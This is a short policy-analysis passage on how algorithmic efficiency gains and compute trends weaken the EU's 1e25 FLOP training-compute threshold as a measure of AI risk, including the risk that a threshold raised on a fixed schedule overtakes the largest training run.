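If growth in training compute slowed but capabilities kept improving for other reasons, the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP would become a worse guide to risk. DeepSeek-V3 took about 4e24 FLOP to train, less than the threshold, but outscored Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly four times the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a 1e25 FLOP model with about 1.1e24 FLOP two years later. The threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a model. A regulator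 who saw fewer models than expected above the threshold could wrongly conclude that AI progress had slowed.

Raising the threshold on a fixed schedule has its own risk, because the rule could stop covering new models if compute growth slows. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and raises it 5x a year to follow the past trend. If compute then grows only 2.5x a year, the threshold overtakes the largest run after 3.3 years. Tying the threshold to the largest run would avoid this, but regulators would need compute figures that developers rarely publish.
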